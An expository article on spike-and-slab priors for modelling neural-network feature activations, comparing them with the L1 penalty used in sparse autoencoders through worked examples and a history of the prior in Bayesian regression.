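# Spike-and-slab priors for feature activations in neural networks

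## Why describe a network's features as absent or present?

A spike-and-slab prior is a probability distribution for a quantity that is often exactly zero. It assigns some probability to zero itself and spreads the rest over a continuous range. In research on how neural networks work internally, this quantity is the strength of a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French or a word being a surname. Most properties do not apply to most inputs, so the prior is a natural candidate for describing feature strengths.

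### Features as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called the *activation vector* x. A language model produces one vector per layer for every token (a word or part of a word). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model whose main activation vector has 512 entries.

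The individual entries often don't have a meaning of their own. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A more promising idea is that each feature corresponds to a *direction* in the space of activation vectors, and that the directions of all the present features add up, each multiplied by its strength. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) build on this idea but define "feature" only loosely. They consider three working definitions and tentatively prefer a property to which a large enough network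 would reliably dedicate a neuron.

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. In *superposition*, a network uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, because the presence of one looks like a faint presence of another whose direction is not quite perpendicular to it. This interference stays low if features are rarely present together.

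### Three features in two dimensions

Take three feature directions in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Suppose feature 1 is present with strength 1 and the others are absent, so the activation vector is (1, 0). A simple way to estimate each feature's strength is to take the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction, which gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. If strengths cannot be negative, replacing the negative estimates with zero gives the correct strengths. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the vector is (1/2, √3/2) and the estimates are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. Replacing the −1 with zero identifies the right features, but at half their strength. If all three are present with strength 1, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, the same as for an input with no features.

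More generally, because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation vector unchanged. The vector (1, 0) could come from strengths (1, 0, 0), (1.3, 0.3, 0.3), or any other (1 + c, c, c). Linear algebra alone doesn't determine which strengths produced the vector, but a rule that favours explanations with few features selects (1, 0, 0).

Elhage and colleagues also analysed three features in two dimensions. In their analysis, the network either drops one feature or places two at opposite ends of a line (an *antipodal pair*) and gives the third its own dimension. They did not include the triangle, although triangles are among the shapes their trained networks form.

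### The linear model and the sparse autoencoder

In symbols, the picture so far is

x = Wz + b + noise.

Here x is the activation vector, with d entries. The matrix W, the *dictionary*, has one column for each of n features, a unit vector giving that feature's direction. In superposition, n is larger than d. The vector z holds the *feature activations*, where z_i is the strength of feature i and zero means the feature is absent. The offset b is the same for every input. The noise covers whatever the features leave unexplained, and the usual assumption is an independent Gaussian error with variance σ² in each entry. Bricken and colleagues write the same decomposition without noise, as an approximate equality. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) explains that including the noise turns this approximation into a statement about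 probability.

Researchers observe only x. They have to infer W and b from the whole dataset and z separately for each input, and finding the sparsest z is hard even when W is known. Bricken and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The dictionary they examine most closely has 4,096 features, and there are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten of them.

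A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) replaces this search with a small neural network. Its encoder subtracts the offset from the activation vector, multiplies by a weight matrix W_e with one row per feature, and adds a bias b_e. A ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero, then yields the feature activations:

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e).

The decoder multiplies these by the dictionary and puts the offset back:

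x̂ = Wz + b.

Training adjusts all the weights together so as to minimise, on average over a large collection of activation vectors,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|.

The squared distance is the *reconstruction loss*. The sum of absolute values is the *L1 penalty*, and the number λ sets its weight.

On the triangle, an encoder whose weights are the three directions performs the dot-product reading described above. When only feature 1 is present, it reconstructs the vector perfectly, and the penalty is λ. When features 1 and 2 are both present, it returns half of each strength, so the reconstruction is half the true vector and the reconstruction loss is 1/4.

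The penalty is needed because the ReLU removes negative values but leaves small positive ones, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, so it does not guarantee a sparse result on its own. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Doubling the length of a dictionary column and halving its coefficient would halve that feature's share of the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of the dictionary vectors to prevent this.

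Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They tried several more powerful dictionary-learning methods but preferred the SAE, partly because it scales and partly because they worried that a stronger method might extract features that the network itself cannot access.

Two numbers usually describe the result. *L0* is the number of non-zero feature activations, averaged over inputs. The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) is

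FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the mean activation vector. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Neither number means much without the other, since a high L0 makes a high FVE easy. L0 is also the thing one would like to penalise directly. But it changes in whole steps, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, and L1 serves as the substitute. The substitute has a cost: according to *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025), looser approximations such as L1 are easier to minimise but may miss the sparsest codes.

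### What the L1 penalty assumes

The penalty is equivalent to a specific assumption about how feature activations are distributed, which can be stated in Bayesian terms. The *prior* is the probability of each possible z before observing x. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed x given a particular z. The *posterior* is the probability of each z given x, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. In the triangle, strengths (1, 0, 0) and (1.3, 0.3, 0.3) produce the same vector, so they have the same likelihood, and only the prior can make one more probable than the other.

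With Gaussian noise, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−‖x − Wz − b‖² / 2σ²). Suppose that the prior treats the features as independent and gives each a density proportional to exp(−β|z_i|), which is a Laplace distribution. Multiply the two, take the logarithm and flip the sign. The most probable z is then the one that minimises

‖x − Wz − b‖² / 2σ² + β Σ|z_i|.

Multiplying through by 2σ² doesn't move the minimum, and it gives the SAE's loss with λ = 2σ²β. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, described this correspondence for models of natural images and credited the basic observation to Harpur and Prager. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, apply it to SAEs on language models. The correspondence is exact for the z that minimizes this loss, which an SAE's encoder only approximates in a single pass.

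Because a ReLU rules out negative values, the Laplace prior reduces to an exponential one, with density βe^(−βz) for z above zero. (*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) also derives the L1 objective from an exponential prior, by a different route.) This density is highest at zero, but the probability of a value of *exactly* zero is nil. The prior therefore has no component for absence, and taken literally it describes every feature as present on every input, usually very faintly. The zeros in an SAE's output come from the ReLU and the penalty's constant downward push on activations.

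The exponential also has just one adjustable number, which has to cover both how often a feature occurs and how strong it is when it does. If a feature occurs on one token in a hundred, always with a strength close to 5, its average strength is 0.05. An exponential distribution with that average puts the chance of a strength above 1 at about two in a billion, when the true figure is one in a hundred. An exponential with an average of 5 predicts a strength above 1 on 82% of tokens, and no average in between matches both the feature's frequency and its strength.

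People who train SAEs need not believe any of this, since one can translate almost any penalty into a prior. But the prior matters more under superposition than in much of statistics, where enough precise data overwhelm a poor one. With more features than dimensions, some values of z, such as (1, 0, 0) and (1.3, 0.3, 0.3), fit the activation vector equally well however small the noise is, so the choice between them still depends on the prior.

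Adding the penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so using this loss amounts to assuming that features are independent of one another and that each token is independent of its neighbours. Lubana and colleagues object to assuming that tokens in text are independent, and Mencattini and colleagues object to the same assumption for neighbouring patches of an image.

### Synthetic features with exact zeros

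Researchers study superposition using artificial data that rest on a different assumption. Elhage and colleagues had no true list of a network's features, so they made one up. Each synthetic feature activation is zero with probability S and otherwise uniformly random between 0 and 1. S can differ between features, but they mostly used a single value for all of them. They included many zeros because most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and most positions in an image do not contain a horizontal edge.

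This is one of the simplest mixtures of a *point mass* (probability concentrated on a single value) and a continuous density. At S = 0.9, a feature is exactly zero on about nine inputs in ten, and on the rest it can have any strength up to 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the uniform density is an arbitrary choice. An exponential or a power law would have been just as natural.

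They then trained a small network to compress the feature activations into fewer dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on S, the probability that a feature was absent. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. At S = 0.8 it stored four, as two antipodal pairs. At S = 0.9 it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The strengths of present features had the same distribution throughout, so the change in the probability of absence was enough to move the network from no superposition to storing all five features in superposition.

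Because absent features are exactly zero, the network's expected error splits into separate terms for inputs with no features present, one feature, two features, and so on. With five features, each absent with probability S = 0.9, 59% of inputs contain none, 33% contain exactly one, and only 8% contain two or more that could interfere with each other. Under an exponential distribution, all five features would be present in every input, so the error could not be split this way.

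Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, write each feature activation as the product of a presence variable, which is 0 or 1, and a strength that is uniform between 0 and 2. Their main experiment uses 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 present at a time. Narrow networks leave some features out. Beyond a critical width every feature gets a direction, and that width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of features present and n is the total. The spread of the strengths affects this width only through a constant factor, but in wide networks the error is proportional to the variance of the strengths. In this theory, how often features occur and how strong they are have different effects, which is a reason to give them separate parameters.

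None of these experiments can establish that the features of a real language model are ever exactly zero, because the experimenters put the zeros in themselves. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how much of their toy networks' behaviour carries over to real ones.

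## What exactly is a spike-and-slab prior, and what has to be chosen?

A spike-and-slab prior gives frequency and strength separate parameters by mixing two distributions. For one feature activation z,

p(z) = (1 − ρ) δ₀(z) + ρ g(z).

Here ρ is the *prior inclusion probability*, the probability we assign to the feature being present before we see the input. The *slab* g is the density of the feature's strength when it is present. The *spike* δ₀ is a point mass at zero.

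The earlier feature occurs on one token in a hundred with a strength close to 5, and no exponential distribution could match it. A spike-and-slab prior fits it with ρ = 0.01 and a Gaussian slab with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5.

### Why the formula is not an ordinary density

An ordinary density gives probabilities as areas under a curve. A single point has no width, so its probability is zero however high the curve is there. In the example, the value 0 has a probability of 0.99, which no density curve can represent. The cumulative probability, the chance that z is at most t, shows this as a jump from 0 to 0.99 at t = 0. It then stays flat until it rises from 0.99 to 1 around t = 5.

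Gottardo and Raftery treat this rigorously in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo With Mixtures of Mutually Singular Distributions*. They measure the size of a set of values by its length, plus one if the set contains zero. Relative to this measure, the prior does have a density, equal to 1 − ρ at zero and ρg(z) everywhere else. The density at zero omits the slab's term, ρg(0), because including it would make the total probability exceed one.

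The first part of this density is a probability, and the second is a probability per unit of strength. Recording strengths in units a tenth as large therefore divides g by ten but leaves 1 − ρ unchanged. As a result, changing the units can switch the *MAP estimate*, the value at which the posterior density is highest, between zero and a positive number. It is safer to compare the probability of absence with the total probability of presence, because both are probabilities. The posterior after observing x is again a point mass plus a continuous part, with new weights. The weight on the continuous part is the *posterior inclusion probability* γ.

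### Gates and magnitudes

The same prior has a second form that is often easier to work with. Toss a biased coin h that comes up 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. Draw a number s from the slab. Then set

z = hs.

The coin is the *gate* and s is the *magnitude*. When the gate is closed, the magnitude has no effect on the activation vector, so we cannot infer it from any amount of data.

Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, learned image features by replacing the Laplace or Cauchy prior in sparse coding, the kind of model Olshausen studied, with this form. Each feature has its own gate probability ρ_i, and when it is present, its magnitude is Gaussian with its own mean μ_i and variance τ_i². They store a bias u_i for each feature and compute ρ_i = 1/(1 + e^(−u_i)), so a bias of −4.6 gives a gate probability of about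 0.01.

Gates also give each *combination* of features a probability. For example, with the three directions in a plane, strengths (1, 0, 0) and (1.3, 0.3, 0.3) produce the same activation vector. If ρ = 0.01, the pattern with only feature 1 present has prior probability ρ(1 − ρ)², or 0.0098, while the pattern with all three present has probability ρ³, or one in a million. The first pattern is therefore 9,801 times as probable as the second before the magnitudes are considered.

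### Choosing the inclusion probability

A choice of ρ is also a prediction about L0. With 10,000 independent features and ρ = 0.01, the number present on an input follows a binomial distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10.

About 95% of inputs should then have between 80 and 120 features present. This range is slightly narrower if some features are common and others rare but the average stays the same. It can be wider only if features depend on one another or ρ varies from input to input.

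An inclusion probability that looks neutral can be a strong assumption. Ishwaran and Rao (2005) note in *Spike and Slab Variable Selection* that statisticians commonly set it to 1/2 and call this an "indifference" prior. For a dictionary of 10,000 features, this prior implies that an average of 5,000 are present on each input.

Instead of fixing ρ, one can give it its own prior, usually a Beta(a, b) distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1, has mean a/(a + b), and becomes narrower as a + b grows. Beta(1, 99), for example, has a mean of 0.01. If all 10,000 features share one ρ drawn from it, the expected number present is still 100, but the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 100 because the modeller no longer knows how active the whole dictionary will be. If each feature has its own independently drawn ρ, the standard deviation for a single input stays at 10.

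A shared, uncertain ρ is useful because evidence about some coefficients informs the estimates for others. Bai, Ročková and George (2020) make this point for regression in *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* and recommend a Beta(1, p) prior when there are p coefficients. Under that prior, the expected number of non-zero coefficients is about one, which is very low for a dictionary, but a little data would mostly correct it. If the gates were visible, ten inputs with 100 features present on each would move the estimate of ρ to 0.009 in a dictionary of 10,000, close to the observed fraction of 0.01.

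The choice between a shared ρ and separate ones depends on how much data there is to estimate each value. A regression has only one coefficient per variable, which is too little to estimate a separate inclusion probability for each. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (Skinner, Guo and Li, 2026) gets separate values from outside the data. A language model ranks the variables by likely relevance, and a formula turns the ranks into inclusion probabilities. (A "feature" in the paper's title is an input variable, such as a medical measurement.) A feature in a network, by contrast, can be present or absent on every token, so its frequency can be learned from the data. Giving all features the same ρ would treat French text and one rare surname as equally common. Goodfellow and colleagues use a separate probability for each feature, and mention that Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla share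 one.

### Choosing the slab

The slab describes only present features. The main options differ in which signs they allow and how often a present feature is faint. The last column below gives the chance that a present feature's strength is within 0.5 of zero, with each slab scaled so that the average absolute strength is 5.

| Slab | Possible strengths | Chance of a faint strength |
|---|---|---|
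| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 5% |
| Gaussian with mean 0 | any sign | 6.4% |
| Exponential | positive | 9.5% |
| Gaussian around 5 with standard deviation 1, truncated at 0 | positive | about 3 in a million |

Non-negative slabs suit SAE features because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, and because a strength of −3 for "this text is in French" would be hard to interpret. A Gaussian slab centred on zero treats a direction and its opposite alike, so it leaves the sign of each dictionary column undetermined. In the plane with three directions, a Gaussian slab also allows another explanation of the vector (1, 0), with strengths (0, −1, −1), which a non-negative slab rules out.

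Gaussian slabs are popular largely because they are convenient. Multiplying a Gaussian slab by a Gaussian noise density gives another Gaussian, up to a constant, so the integral over a feature's magnitude has a simple formula. Exponential and truncated Gaussian slabs are nearly as convenient, since both give a truncated Gaussian posterior for a single feature.

The slab's mean affects how easily present and absent features can be distinguished. With a zero-mean Gaussian or an exponential slab, the density of a present feature's activation is highest right next to zero, where the feature is hardest to tell from an absent one. A slab with a mean well above zero separates the two. Goodfellow and colleagues note that sparse coding has no counterpart to their slab mean μ, so it cannot set the typical strength of active features independently of how many are active.

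*Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors* (2017) lists sensitivity to the slab's width and to the inclusion probability among the drawbacks of spike-and-slab priors. Some statisticians use slabs with heavier tails, such as Student's t or the Cauchy distribution, so that the prior pulls large values less strongly towards zero.

The values of μ_i and τ_i are meaningful only once the dictionary's scale is fixed, so Goodfellow and colleagues constrain its columns to length one, much as Cunningham and colleagues do in their SAEs. Regression papers can also confuse readers because they often write the slab variance as a multiple of the noise variance σ², which makes their τ² a ratio.

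Giving each feature its own ρ, μ and τ adds few parameters. A dictionary of 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the size that Bricken and colleagues examine most closely, contains about 2.1 million numbers, and the separate parameters add 12,288.

### How the spike acquired a width

Statisticians developed the prior for linear regression, y = Xβ + noise, to find which of many measured variables help predict an outcome. The equation has the same form as x = Wz + b + noise, with X in place of the dictionary W and the coefficients β in place of the feature activations z. But in regression the analyst already has X and estimates one β for the whole dataset, whereas a feature model has to learn W and infer a new z for every input.

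Ishwaran and Rao trace the method to Lempers (1971) and to Mitchell and Beauchamp (1988). The name described the shape of the prior, a flat uniform density with a spike at exactly zero.

In 1993 George and McCulloch changed the spike. They drew negligible coefficients from a normal distribution with a small variance v₀ and the others from one with a large variance v₁. George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, explain how to choose the two variances from a "threshold of practical significance", the size δ below which a coefficient is not worth including. The two densities cross at ±δ when

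δ² = ln(v₁/v₀) / (1/v₀ − 1/v₁).

For example, if the spike has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the slab has one of 5, the threshold δ is about 0.28. If the spike is a point mass, the threshold is zero, so any nonzero coefficient, however small, will enter the model given enough data.

A spike with some width also solved a computational problem. Their method used Gibbs sampling, which explores the posterior by redrawing one unknown at a time while holding the rest fixed. If the spike is a point mass at zero and a coefficient is currently zero, its gate must be closed, because a continuous slab has no chance of producing an exact zero. While the gate is closed, the coefficient must stay at zero, so the sampler can never leave this state. In 1996, Geweke made sampling with a point mass possible by drawing each gate together with its coefficient.

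In a further departure from the original, Ishwaran and Rao gave each coefficient a normal distribution with its own variance, and gave the variances a continuous prior with one peak near zero and a long right tail. They did this because analysts find it hard to choose two variances and a mixing weight by hand, and a poor choice results in a model with too few or too many coefficients. They also put a uniform prior on the mixing weight, so that the data could determine the size of the model. Their definition of a spike-and-slab model requires every variance to be above zero, so no coefficient is ever exactly zero.

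The name has covered both kinds of prior ever since. *Model Selection for SLOPE Models* (2026) presents the two-normal version first and then gives the point mass as an alternative. Skinner and colleagues cite the 1993 paper for the point-mass version, although the spike in that paper had a width.

### Which priors allow a feature to be absent?

Under a point-mass prior, the event "this feature is absent" has a probability, such as 0.97. This is visible in samples from the posterior, where many coefficients "are actually zeros", according to *MCMC for Spike and Slab Regression* (2025), a software package's entry on CRAN.

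With a narrow normal spike, z has zero probability of being exactly 0, both before and after seeing the data. We can instead compute the probability that z came from the slab, which *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (Malsiner-Walli and Wagner, 2018) uses for selection. A closed gate then means that z is small rather than zero. This distinction is often harmless in a regression with a few dozen variables, but in a large dictionary many small activations add up. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 features have closed gates and a spike with standard deviation 0.1. Together they contribute about 9,900 × 0.01 = 99 to the expected squared length of the activation vector. A hundred present features of strength 5, in nearly perpendicular directions, contribute roughly 2,500. About 4% of the expected squared length would therefore come from features classed as negligible.

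The *spike-and-slab lasso* of Ročková and George uses two Laplace distributions, a sharp one with a large rate λ₀ and a broad one with a small rate λ₁. Bai and colleagues describe it as a bridge. Setting λ₀ = λ₁ gives back the L1 penalty, and letting λ₀ grow without limit gives the point mass. In between, the strength of the penalty depends on the coefficient. If p is the probability that a coefficient of a given size came from the slab, the local penalty rate is

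λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p).

With a spike rate of λ₀ = 20, a slab rate of λ₁ = 1 and a prior slab probability of ρ = 0.01, a coefficient of 0.2 has a probability p = 0.02 of coming from the slab and a penalty rate of 19.6. At 0.4, p is 0.5. At 0.6, p is 0.98 and the penalty rate is only 1.4. The prior therefore shrinks small coefficients toward zero much more strongly than large ones.

The most probable set of coefficients under this prior (the MAP estimate) contains exact zeros, which makes the prior convenient for selecting variables. But the posterior distribution gives zero probability to z = 0, as it does with the plain L1 penalty.

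The *horseshoe* prior of Carvalho, Polson and Scott has no gate. Each coefficient is normal, with a standard deviation equal to a global scale times a local one. The local scale comes from a half-Cauchy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that very large values are common. The resulting density rises logarithmically to infinity at zero and falls off in the tails as the inverse square of the distance from zero (*The Horseshoe Estimator*, 2014). The prior still has no point mass at zero, because the probability of lying within a distance ε of zero approaches zero as ε does.

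The horseshoe prior is named for the distribution of its *shrinkage weight*, the fraction by which the prior pulls an observation towards zero. In the standard case this distribution is U-shaped, with two-thirds of the probability below 1/4 or above 3/4, so most coefficients are either shrunk nearly to zero or left nearly unchanged. One minus this weight behaves somewhat like an inclusion probability, but *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) calls it a "pseudo" posterior inclusion probability because it is not formally one. *Achieving Parsimony in Bayesian VARs with the Horseshoe Prior* (2017) points out that the global scale plays the same role as ρ. The original horseshoe resembles a spike-and-slab prior with an infinitely wide slab, and a later "regularized" version resembles one with a finite slab.

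According to *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference in High-dimensional Regression* (2023), Ročková showed that the spike-and-slab lasso, which uses a continuous prior, also attains the best possible error rate when estimating a sparse set of means. Many statisticians had believed that the theoretical guarantees of spike-and-slab methods required a point mass. A narrow spike may do as well as a point mass for estimating feature strengths accurately, but only a point mass provides a probability that a feature is literally absent.

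### When the number of features is unknown

So far the number of features, n, has been fixed. A *beta process* removes the need to choose it by describing an infinite collection of features, each with its own inclusion probability ρ. It is the limit, as n grows, of drawing n inclusion probabilities from Beta(α/n, 1). The expected number of features present on an input is nα/(n + α), which approaches α, and most of the features become extremely rare. In the limit, the expected number of features with an inclusion probability between u and v is α ln(v/u). With α = 100, about 230 features are expected to occur on 1% to 10% of inputs, another 230 on 0.1% to 1%, and the same number in each tenfold range below that.

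Averaging over the inclusion probabilities leaves a prior on the gates alone, called the *Indian buffet process*. The name comes from a metaphor in which inputs are customers and features are dishes at an endless buffet. The first input has a Poisson number of features with mean α. Input number t has each earlier feature with probability m/t, where m is the number of previous inputs that had it, plus a Poisson number of new features with mean α/t. With α = 100, the second input has on average 50 old features and 50 new ones, and the hundredth has 99 old and one new.

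Every input therefore has α features on average, and after N inputs the expected number of distinct features is

α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) ≈ α(ln N + 0.58).

The expected number of features grows very slowly with the number of inputs. For α = 100, it is about 750 after a thousand inputs and about 2,340 after 8 billion, the number of activation vectors on which Bricken and colleagues trained. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 features. Matching that total would require an average of around 5,600 features per input. As with the exponential prior, a single parameter controls two quantities, in this case the number of features present on each input and the total number of features.

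A two-parameter version separates the number of features per input from the total number of features. It adds a parameter c, so that input t has an expected αc/(c + t − 1) new features, and a feature present in m earlier inputs recurs with probability m/(c + t − 1). With α = 100 and c = 100, each input still has 100 features on average, but the expected total after 8 billion inputs is about 182,000. Both versions describe only the gates, so the magnitudes still need a slab. Both also ignore the order of the inputs.

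### Priors on weights

The same name is also used in work on a network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Bai, Song and Cheng (2019), in *Adaptive Variational Bayesian Inference for Sparse Deep Neural Network*, place a gate on every connection, with a uniform or Gaussian slab for the connections that remain. Srinivas, Subramanya and Babu (2016), in *Training Sparse Neural Networks*, multiply each weight by a learned gate to compress image classifiers. They reduced one small network, LeNet-5, from 431,000 parameters to 17,900 with almost no change in accuracy.

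After training, a weight's gate is either open for every input or closed for every input, while a feature activation's gate can change with each token. For a dictionary of 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, a prior on the dictionary's entries involves about 2.1 million gates in total, and a prior on the activations involves 4,096 new gates per token. A closed gate on a weight means that the network can do without a connection, whereas a closed gate on an activation means that a property does not apply to this input.

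The distinction is easiest to miss when the gated weights are the dictionary. *Tutorial for Bayesian Factor Models* (2026) applies a spike-and-slab lasso to the *loadings*, the equivalent of the entries of W. This expresses a belief that each feature involves only a few of the measured variables, or in a network, a few neurons. Such a feature could still be present on every input. Under superposition, we would instead expect features to be spread over many neurons and present on few inputs.

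## How does the prior decide whether a single feature is present?

Suppose that only one feature could be present in an activation vector, and that we already know its direction w, the offset b and the noise variance σ². Then x − b is z times w, plus noise. Taking the dot product with w leaves a single number,

y = w·(x − b) = z + e,

where e is Gaussian with variance σ² because w has length one. The rest of the vector is perpendicular to w and contains only noise, so y holds all the information that x provides about z. (When several features overlap, the others contribute to y too, and we can't judge each one separately.)

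### The posterior odds of presence

There are two possible explanations of y. If the feature is absent, y is pure noise with variance σ². If it is present, and the slab is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², then y is the sum of two independent Gaussians and has variance σ² + τ². By Bayes' rule, the odds of presence are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of these two densities at y. Taking logarithms gives

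log(γ/(1 − γ)) = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) − ½ log(1 + τ²/σ²) + (y²/2)(1/σ² − 1/(σ² + τ²)).

Suppose ρ = 0.01, σ² = 1 and τ² = 9, so the standard deviation is 1 for the noise and 3 for the strength of a present feature. The first term, the prior log odds, is then −4.60. The second is −1.15, which is negative because a present feature can produce a wider range of observations, leaving less probability for values near zero. The third, the evidence from the size of the observation, is 0.45y². The three terms add up to 0.45y² − 5.75.

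The feature is equally likely to be present or absent when |y| is about 3.57. At y = 3, the posterior inclusion probability γ is only 0.155. Noise alone produces a value at least that far from zero only once in 370 inputs, but the feature is also rare, so most observations of this size are noise. At y = 5, γ is 0.996. An observation of exactly zero lowers the probability only from 0.01 to 0.003, because a present feature can be faint or the noise can cancel it.

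The cut-off is higher for rarer features, rising from 2.73 at ρ = 0.1 to 4.23 at ρ = 0.001. In practice we have to learn ρ, and Johnstone and Silverman (2004), in *Needles and straw in haystacks*, do so by choosing the value that makes the whole set of observations most probable. In one simulation, they compared this method with a fixed cut-off that ignores ρ. They gave half of 1,000 coefficients a strength of 3, set the rest to zero, and added noise of variance 1. Setting every observation below 3.72 to zero and keeping the others produced a total squared error of 3,672. Using the noisy observations unchanged would have given about 1,000, and their method gave 857.

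Even the cut-off that gives the fewest errors on average can miss most of the inputs on which a feature is present. In the example with ρ = 0.01, the feature is present on about 100 of 10,000 inputs. The best rule, "present if γ is above 1/2", detects only 26 of these and adds three or four false detections. It misses so many because a zero-mean slab makes small strengths common, and these are hard to distinguish from noise.

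If the slab has a mean of μ instead of zero, the last term of the formula becomes

y²/2σ² − (y − μ)²/2(σ² + τ²).

The earlier feature has strengths around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its cut-off is 3.39, and the rule misses only 7.5% of the inputs that contain it. Some of this improvement comes from larger strengths, which average 5 here and 2.4 under the zero-mean slab.

### Estimating the strength

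If the feature is present, its strength has a Gaussian posterior with mean

τ²y/(σ² + τ²),

which is 0.9y in the zero-mean example. Allowing for the chance that it is absent, the posterior mean is γ × 0.9y. This is 0.42 at y = 3 and 4.48 at y = 5.

The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error, but it can misdescribe a single input. At y = 3, the feature is either absent, with a probability of about 85%, or present with a strength near 2.7. The posterior mean is 0.42, which is an unlikely strength in either case. It is also exactly zero only when y is zero.

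Johnstone and Silverman prefer the posterior *median*, which is exactly zero for observations below a cut-off and rises steeply but continuously above it. In the example, this cut-off is also about 3.57, because the median becomes nonzero almost exactly when the probability of presence exceeds one half.

A Gaussian slab reduces every strength by the same proportion, here 10%. The reduction is only 0.5 at y = 5 but 5 at y = 50. Johnstone and Silverman's theory requires tails at least as heavy as an exponential's, which excludes Gaussian slabs. With a Laplace slab of the same variance, the reduction is about 0.47 for any large observation.

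### What the L1 penalty does to the same observation

With a Laplace prior and no spike, the MAP estimate minimises

(y − z)²/2σ² + β|z|.

For positive z, the slope of this expression is zero at z = y − σ²β. If that value is negative, the minimum is at zero. Negative observations behave symmetrically, so the estimate moves y towards zero by t = σ²β, stopping at zero. This is called *soft thresholding*, and in the SAE's loss t equals λ/2. *Hard thresholding* sets observations below the cut-off in magnitude to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

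With the same cut-off of 3.57 for both priors, soft thresholding reduces an observation of 5 to 1.43, whereas the spike-and-slab posterior mean is 4.48. The systematic underestimation of present features is called *shrinkage*. An SAE's encoder can compute the soft threshold exactly for a single non-negative feature, using w as its weights and −t as its bias, because the ReLU then returns y − t or zero, whichever is larger.

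The L1 penalty ties shrinkage to sparsity because β controls both. A cut-off of 3.57 requires β = 3.57, which corresponds to an average prior strength of 0.28. If we instead match β to the average strength of a present feature, 2.4, the cut-off falls to 0.42, and noise alone exceeds it on 68% of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues see little reason to think that realistic data link the two so closely. Under a spike-and-slab prior, lowering ρ raises the cut-off without reducing the estimated strength of a feature that is clearly present. (Gated and JumpReLU SAEs also separate the cut-off from the strength.)

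Shrinkage adds the most error when features are rare and strong. In another of Johnstone and Silverman's simulations, five of 1,000 coefficients had a strength of 7, and soft and hard thresholding both used a cut-off of 3.72. The average total squared error was 76 for soft thresholding and 7 for hard. Shrinkage accounts for nearly all of the difference, since taking 3.72 from each of five coefficients adds about 69 to the squared error. When the five strengths were 3, below the cut-off, the errors were nearly equal, at 42 and 39.

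The effect also appears when researchers learn the dictionary from data. In *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning*, Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani (2011) hid 10% of the entries in several datasets and tested how well different models predicted them. On 144-pixel patches of natural images, the methods performed similarly with few features. With 192 features, more than the number of pixels, the spike-and-slab model did much better than the others. On word counts from newsgroup posts, L1 reconstructed too few non-zero entries, which Mohamed and colleagues attribute to shrinkage.

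The spike-and-slab model averages over the posterior, while L1 optimisation returns a single estimate, so averaging could explain part of the spike-and-slab model's gain. But on the image patches, a Laplace model that also averaged over the posterior still did worse than the spike-and-slab model, so the prior itself probably mattered.

### Why a Laplace prior produces zeros at all

Like the exponential prior, a Laplace prior gives zero probability to a strength of exactly zero, even after we observe y. In the example with β = 3.57 and y = 3, the MAP estimate is zero, but the posterior mean is 0.51, and there is a 42% chance that the strength is above 0.5. The MAP estimate is zero only because the posterior density is highest there. The posterior mean is not zero, and a sample from the posterior would not be either.

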